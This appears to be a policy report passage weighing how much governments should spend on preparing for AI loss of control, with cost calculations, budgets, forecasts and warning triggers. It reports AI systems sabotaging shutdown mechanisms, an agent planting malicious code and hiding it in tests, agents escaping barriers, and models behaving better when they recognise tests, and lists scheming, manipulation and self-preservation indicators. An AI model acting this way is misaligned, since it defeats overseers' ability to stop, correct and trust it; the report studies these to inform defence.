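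Sunstein's limits matter because the calculation fails if the possible loss has no ceiling. As *L* grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and eventually any chance, however small, justifies any expense. A government that accepted this would have to follow the advice of whoever described the worst disaster. That advice could also be contradictory, because someone could reply that a national shutdown system had a one in a trillion chance of falling under a hostile AI's control and causing the same catastrophe, which would be an equally good reason not to build one.

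Putting a price on the loss avoids treating it as infinite, but it doesn't settle much, because nobody could tell in advance whether a preparation would reduce the loss by one part in a thousand or one part in a million. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the deaths of about 70 million people would count as a loss of £140 trillion. A £20 million preparation that reduced that loss by one part in a thousand would break even if the yearly probability of the loss were 1 in 7,000. If it reduced the loss by one part in a million, the probability would have to be 1 in 7.

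A government could instead ignore every risk below some minimum probability, as the older British method did with its threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. That excludes the most far-fetched scenarios, but whether a risk is ignored can depend on how officials divide it up. A danger with a 1 in 20,000 annual chance would meet the threshold as a single entry, but if officials split it into ten equally likely entries, each would fall below it.

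Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, object that officials already focus on worst cases and neglect their probability. Sunstein, who popularized the term "probability neglect", would agree that fear of the worst case can lead to bad policy. The argument for AI planning should therefore rest on cases where the losses are large but finite and a response could plausibly reduce them. If a modest plan is worth its cost on those grounds, the chance that it might also help prevent extinction is a bonus. Officials should be much more suspicious of a programme that is worthwhile only because of that chance.

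### Does a 5% chance compel action?

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. The 5% is hypothetical, and the paper concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, although it cites early signs from experiments and from products in use.

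The 5% in the claim has no stated period, so it could mean very different annual risks. It is about 1% a year if it covers five years and about 0.05% a year if it covers a century. On the invented figures above, the £20 million preparation breaks even at an annual risk of 0.4%, so it would be worth buying if the 5% covered one year or five, but not if it covered a century. The £200 million programme would be worth buying only if the 5% covered a single year.

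The worst case would cost much more than £100 billion, which strengthens the institute's argument. But a plan would probably prevent the smallest share of the loss in that case, so a 5% chance might justify research but not a response plan.

If a £100 billion loss has a 5% chance of happening each year, a £20 million preparation breaks even by preventing 0.4% of the harm, which almost any competent plan should manage. A £20 billion programme would have to prevent four times the total harm to break even, which is impossible. A yearly probability of 5% would therefore make it very hard to defend having no plan, but would leave open whether to spend a great deal.

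### What governments spend

The United States spends little even on studying these dangers. Its AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill before Congress would double that. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, told the July hearing that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. He had proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew the amendment. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the American centre's budget is about one-eighth the size of that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year.

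Britain announced more money in the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an extra £120 million for the institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The Cabinet Office had described the government's larger commitments on biosecurity in July. The amounts cover different and mostly unstated periods, so they show scale and little more:

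| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Network of National Biosecurity Centres | £1.83 billion |
| Health protection measures supporting a new pandemic strategy | about £1 billion |
| AI biosecurity: a new laboratory, surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million |
| Extra funding for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in the country's cyber defences | £70 million |
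| First phase of a "cyber shield" that uses AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million |

Little of the AI money is for loss of control. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security. Biosecurity is the largest item in that total, and the total excludes the agentic unit.

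The unit is the closest thing in the Budget to funding for a loss-of-control response. It could write a plan and take responsibility for it, but we can't infer from its funding that a plan exists. If the £40 million lasts four years and the unit would prevent 5% of a £100 billion loss, it breaks even when the yearly probability of that loss is 0.2%. If the money lasts only one year, the break-even probability is 0.8%. An official could believe either probability without holding extreme views about AI.

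The biosecurity centres will receive about 46 times as much as the agentic unit, but that ratio doesn't show that AI is underfunded. Secure laboratories are expensive to build, whereas investigators mostly need salaries and computers. Covid-19 also killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, while no AI system has yet escaped human control in a way that was hard to reverse. A critic would have to show that the next £10 million would do more good in the unit than in a laboratory. Neither critics nor defenders of the present division seem to have published that comparison.

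### False alarms and emergency powers

A plan's budget leaves out the cost of using the plan by mistake. Suppose a shutdown procedure wrongly disconnects a major data centre once every five years, and each mistake costs hospitals, shops and banks £300 million. That adds £60 million a year, which raises the plan's annual cost from £20 million to £80 million and the break-even probability from 0.4% to 1.6%. Most of the added cost would disappear if the first alarm led only to urgent telephone calls and a shutdown needed stronger evidence.

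Preparation can itself cause a false alarm. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. The problem might be worse for an AI agency, because people can at least see that tornadoes exist. If the agency shut down a data centre over a false alarm, companies might hesitate to obey the next shutdown order, and ministers might hesitate to give one.

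The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned in October 2026 that public alarm about AI could make officials comfortable with using emergency powers before any real emergency has happened. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and defined a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. A governor who declares an emergency under these laws may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

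The Cato Institute points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when states argued about the limits of emergency powers only after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. For AI, Cato wants emergency declarations to require objective triggers, confirmed by technical experts independent of the company involved, and to lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days. It also wants the law to list which powers officials may use.

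This is an argument for planning carefully, and also for planning sooner in one respect, because legislators can write fairer limits before they know which governor will benefit from them. Britain already has some of these safeguards. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days if Parliament has not approved them. The demand for independent confirmation is harder to meet if an AI system is spreading by the hour. The Cato Institute answers that governors could still act in the first hours. That would work if the law allowed a brief shutdown on weaker evidence and required confirmation to continue it.

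Overreaction can cost more than the original emergency. Mueller and Stewart note that the September 11 attacks led the United States into expensive wars, and in their 2011 article they call avoiding overreaction by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. A government with no plan for AI might be more likely to overreact, because frightened ministers would not know which milder measures were available.

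### What voters reward

Low spending on AI planning may result from electoral politics rather than a careful comparison of returns, which would be a better reason for it. Healy and Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief payments. On average, they did not respond to spending on preparation, even though each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage before the end of the next election cycle.

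Disaster relief is often paid to particular people, who know whom to thank. Preparation usually pays for something shared, such as a flood barrier, and its benefits may appear after the president who funded it has left office. Voters cannot see the damage it prevented, and they may doubt that the government will spend the money well. A plan for an AI emergency has all of these disadvantages, and it also lacks the support that a flood barrier gets from people who remember the last flood.

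The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a later study, from 2022, which found that voters were more interested in preparation than researchers had thought, and that legislators failed to take advantage of this. Both findings could be true, because politicians who wrongly believe that voters don't care will still spend too little on preparation.

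The political explanation gives the critics only limited support, because the same incentives hold back spending on floods and pandemics. If governments neglect all preparation, the next pound may be worth even more in flood defence than in AI, as Healy and Malhotra's estimate that a dollar of preparation is worth $15 suggests. Their evidence also concerns American presidents and natural disasters, whereas the British officials who score the risk register don't stand for election. The political explanation does undermine the assumption that a small budget must reflect a judgement that the danger is small. Ministers who want credit for such a judgement would need to produce the comparison behind it.

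## What evidence should change the priority

A minister can defend a small budget for AI planning without claiming that the danger is small. The minister can argue that it makes sense to wait because the evidence is poor now and will be better in a year or two. This argument is right for some preparations.

### When waiting is rational

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that somebody wants to develop. A developer who waits a year can still build, but nobody can turn a finished development back into wilderness. If people will soon know more about what the area is worth to them, there is value in keeping the choice open, which economists call option value.

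Money spent on an emergency preparation also cannot be recovered, so the same reasoning can favour delay. Suppose a preparation has a one-off cost of £300 million. It will save £800 million on average if the danger is serious and nothing if the danger is slight, and officials think the two cases equally likely. Buying it now would save £400 million on average, for a net gain of £100 million.

Now suppose that research will settle the question within a year. Officials who wait will buy only if the danger is serious. If the delay reduces the benefit by £80 million, they gain £420 million in the serious case and lose nothing in the other, for an average of £210 million. Waiting is better, even though buying now would have been worthwhile.

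The answer changes if waiting loses more than £300 million of the benefit. That can easily happen if the emergency may arrive before a late purchase is ready. Lead time is how long a preparation takes to put in place, and warning time is how long officials have between a usable warning and the harm. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, officials who wait for the warning cannot prepare in time, so waiting does not keep their options open. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then favours acting early, because the harm may be irreversible.

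Waiting also makes sense only if better evidence is coming. A government that postpones a decision without asking AI companies how often their agents misbehave has little reason to expect to know more next year.

### How much warning the forecasts allow

Some prominent AI timelines became much shorter in November 2026. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, had spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, but it was very unsure of that number.

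Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

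In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's findings were the biggest reason for the change. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%.

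A forecast that changed this much because of one assessment could change back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

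Naam's main objection is that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He calculates that on real research work, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The companies' own reports support part of his case. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but only to 46%, and people remained central to the work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

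Other forecasters are in between. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades.

Officials can't use past accuracy to decide whom to believe about the worst outcomes. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which both experts and proven forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The study found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term existential risk.

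None of these forecasts gives a date for a loss of control, because a superhuman AI researcher might stay under control and a less capable agent might escape. The pace of progress matters more to planners than the date, because it determines how long they would have between the first clear warning and the danger. Suppose a bounded loss of control becomes possible once the length of tasks that agents can complete has doubled four times since the warning. Teige reports that METR's November update found this length doubling about every 3.6 months, which would give planners about 14 months. If it doubled only once a year on real work, they would have four years.

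However, doublings are a rough guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI moved from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The lead times here are also estimates:

| Preparation | Lead time | With 14 months' warning | With four years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
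| A duty officer and a tested contact list | 1–2 months | Could wait, but would save almost nothing | Could wait, but would save almost nothing |
| A legal power to order a shutdown | 12–18 months | Start now | Can wait for better evidence |
| Reliable ways to find hidden copies | 3–5 years, if researchers succeed | Probably too late, so start now | Start now, because it may take longer than the warning |

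The estimate for the law is not pessimistic. The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still not law a year later. Officials would also lose some of the warning time arguing about what the warning meant. METR needed almost three months to examine one company and publish its conclusions.

Slower forecasts therefore give a good reason to delay the shutdown law, but not to delay the search for hidden copies. They also give little reason to delay the contact list, which costs so little that waiting to learn more would save almost nothing. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the fast forecasts allow, or if it fails when events take longer. A permanent team that a government could afford for only one year would fail the second test.

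### How far an incident should move an estimate

Suppose an official puts the chance of a bounded loss of control in the coming year at 1%, and then an AI agent breaks out of a test. How far the estimate should rise depends on how much more likely such a breakout is in a year when the risk is serious enough to end in an emergency than in other years. If it would happen in 60% of those serious years and 20% of other years, it is three times as likely in the serious years.

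Out of 10,000 years like this one, 100 would end in an emergency, and 60 of those would include a breakout first. Of the other 9,900 years, 1,980 would also include a breakout. An emergency would therefore follow in 60 of the 2,040 years with a breakout, or about 3%. The same calculation is shorter with odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and a breakout is three times as likely in a year that ends in an emergency, so a breakout raises the odds to 3 to 99.

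A probability of 3% is still below the 4% at which the £200 million programme discussed earlier would break even. To reach 4% from 1%, the official would need evidence about four times as likely in a year that ends in an emergency as in one that doesn't. An official who started at 0.1% would need evidence about 42 times as likely. Two reasonable people with different starting estimates can therefore read about the same incident and still disagree about the programme.

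Several independent incidents can raise the estimate quickly. Three of them, each three times as likely before an emergency as otherwise, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the estimate from 1% to 21%. But if the same badly configured test software caused all three, then once the first has revealed the fault, the second and third are likely whether or not the wider risk is serious. If those two are each only 1.1 times as likely before an emergency, all three incidents together raise the estimate to about 3.5%, barely more than the first did alone.

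The July 2026 cases were mostly of this kind. OpenAI's September incident deserves more weight than another case like those would, because the agent got past a deliberate barrier.

A contained incident is harder to interpret because the agent's escape suggests danger, while the operator's success in stopping it suggests that the safeguards work. If an escape is three times as likely when an emergency is coming as when it isn't, and successful containment is half as likely, the odds of an emergency rise by only half, so a 1% probability becomes about 1.5%. The figure for containment should depend on how the incident ended. Containment is good evidence about the next case if monitoring software raised an alarm and staff followed a rehearsed procedure, but poor evidence if a stranger happened to notice the escape.

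### How people misread near misses

People tend to judge a decision too favourably when luck prevents a bad outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had participants judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped investigating a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded, and in another the flaw destroyed it. In a third, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of how it happened to be facing the sun. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

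They also had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to drive or stay put. Driving through a severe sandstorm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Some participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. When the forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, about three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of those given no such history. The earlier luck was not a good reason to drive, because both groups knew the chance of failure.

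In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who learned only that a hurricane had spared their house became less inclined to buy insurance. The effect weakened or reversed when the description included a sign of how close the disaster had come, such as a tree that had fallen on a neighbour's car.

These were hypothetical choices by individuals, and ministers have advisers, but the findings still suggest how governments should report AI incidents. Reporting only that an agent caused no real-world harm invites the first reaction. A fuller report would also include what stopped the agent, how long that took, and what would have happened if the reviewer who rejected its code had been away.

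### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies deal with ambiguous signs by deciding in advance what to look for. American agencies developed the "indications and warning" method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology adapted it to loss of control. The method distinguishes between an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be a sign of danger, and an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

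The institute lists seven indicators and suggests ways to watch for most of them. The checks below for manipulation and self-preservation are this report's additions. The institute leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, so the last column gives this report's proposed first response to each indicator.

| Indicator | What to watch for | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to obey | Missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning, or invented explanations | Stop relying on the model's own account and retest it |
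| Manipulation of users, operators or other AI systems | Messages that press people or other agents for access | Cut off contact with anyone who can grant access |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | Check the agent's claims against independent records |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | Unannounced shutdown drills | Restrict use until operators can reliably stop the system |
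| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Unusual network connections, permission requests or data transfers | Disconnect the agent, tell the cyber agency and search for copies |
| Pursuit of a wrong goal that looked right in training | Targets met by harmful means, or failures in new settings | Withdraw the system from those settings |
| Drift: safe behaviour that erodes, or a system that changes itself | Unlogged changes to the model | Restore an earlier version and trace the change |

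An indicator alone cannot be a trigger, because the institute had already found evidence of all seven by February. In one Palisade Research experiment, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The institute therefore adds warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in products, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures do not work.

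The levels are hard to apply to the incidents that followed. The agent that tried to plant malicious code in the British tests of July 2026 arguably showed three indicators together with concealment, which suggests level 4. But it did so in an evaluation, which suggests level 1. A government using the scale would have to decide before an incident which criterion takes precedence. Otherwise, officials could choose whichever level suited them afterwards.

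The institute acknowledges that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that they may act faster than people can respond. A government should therefore start its slowest preparations when the lowest levels are reached. Waiting until level 4 to draft a shutdown law would waste the time that the earlier levels provide.

### Observations that should move the priority

A useful trigger is something specific that someone outside the company could confirm, with a stated next step. The proposals below use existing bodies where possible.

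| Observation | Who could observe it | Step it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| **Raising the priority** | | |
| An agent keeps running outside its developer's systems after attempts to stop it | The developer, cloud companies and Britain's National Agentic Security Unit | Start an emergency response and fund a permanent team to find copies |
| An agent gets past a working barrier during ordinary commercial use | Customers and developers, if the law requires them to report it | Give loss of control its own entry on the risk register and rehearse a response with ministers |
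| A company cannot tell within a day whether an attack came from its own agents | The victim and the National Cyber Security Centre | Require developers to keep searchable logs and staff an emergency line |
| AI systems choose and run most of a company's research without human approval | The AI Security Institute or METR, with full access | Bring forward the shutdown power and place inspectors in the company |
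| **Lowering the priority** | | |
| Oversight holds in repeated independent tests as models become more capable | The AI Security Institute and its foreign counterparts | Stop expanding specialised response teams |
| Cloud companies quickly find and remove harmless test programs in unannounced drills | The National Agentic Security Unit | Move most of the response into ordinary cyber plans |
| Two years of compulsory, audited reports show deviations becoming rarer for each million agent runs | A regulator | Review the priority every two years instead of every six months |
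| AI stops getting better at long research tasks for two years despite more spending | Companies that publish such figures, with outside checks | Postpone expensive measures that have short lead times |

The first observation would justify the largest change in priority. If it were 20 times as likely in a year that ends in a bounded loss of control as in a year that doesn't, it would raise a 1% estimate of that outcome to about 17%. It would also be the least useful as a warning, because the emergency might already have begun. The second and third observations are weaker evidence but could come early enough for a government to act.

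Evidence for lowering the priority takes longer to collect. If oversight held in all 300 independent trials, officials could be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such trials. But a company might run millions of agents, so a failure rate just below 1% could mean tens of thousands of failures. The trials would also have to resemble ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. If companies can choose what to report, a year without reported deviations is even weaker evidence and should hardly lower the estimated risk.

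Current independent tests are not good enough for either half of the table. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, and gave the company a chance to edit the summary. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, but the public could not see most of the important evidence. Capability is also becoming harder to track, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. That would help with the fourth and eighth rows if outsiders could check the figures.

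### Whether anyone would obey the triggers

The most serious objection to this approach is that people move or ignore triggers once they reach them. AI companies already make "if-then commitments" to take a stated safety measure if a dangerous capability appears. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' thresholds differ substantially, that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a company has crossed one, and that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Disagreement about where a threshold lies has also blocked action in climate negotiations.

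Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and METR's findings and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR had said in September that its evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. An outsider could therefore suspect that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but had no authority to declare it. Companies sometimes make such declarations themselves. The blogger The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated one of its Astra models "High" for AI self-improvement in November.

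Governments could make their own triggers harder to avoid by basing them on specific events. It is easier to establish whether a program was still running six hours after its developer tried to stop it than whether research has accelerated "dramatically". An independent body could declare that the event had occurred, and ministers would then have 14 days to take the agreed step or explain to Parliament why they refused. They could still change a badly chosen trigger, but they would have to do so in public.

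A trigger can also commit a government to too much. Before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Britain signed contracts that committed it to buying vaccine once the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The declaration depended on how widely the virus had spread, not on how dangerous it was. The disease was milder than officials had feared, and Britain was left with millions of unused doses, partly because one of the two contracts had no break clause. A trigger for AI should therefore start by committing ministers to steps they can reverse, such as staffing an emergency line or disconnecting one customer's servers for a day, and require further evidence before anything larger.
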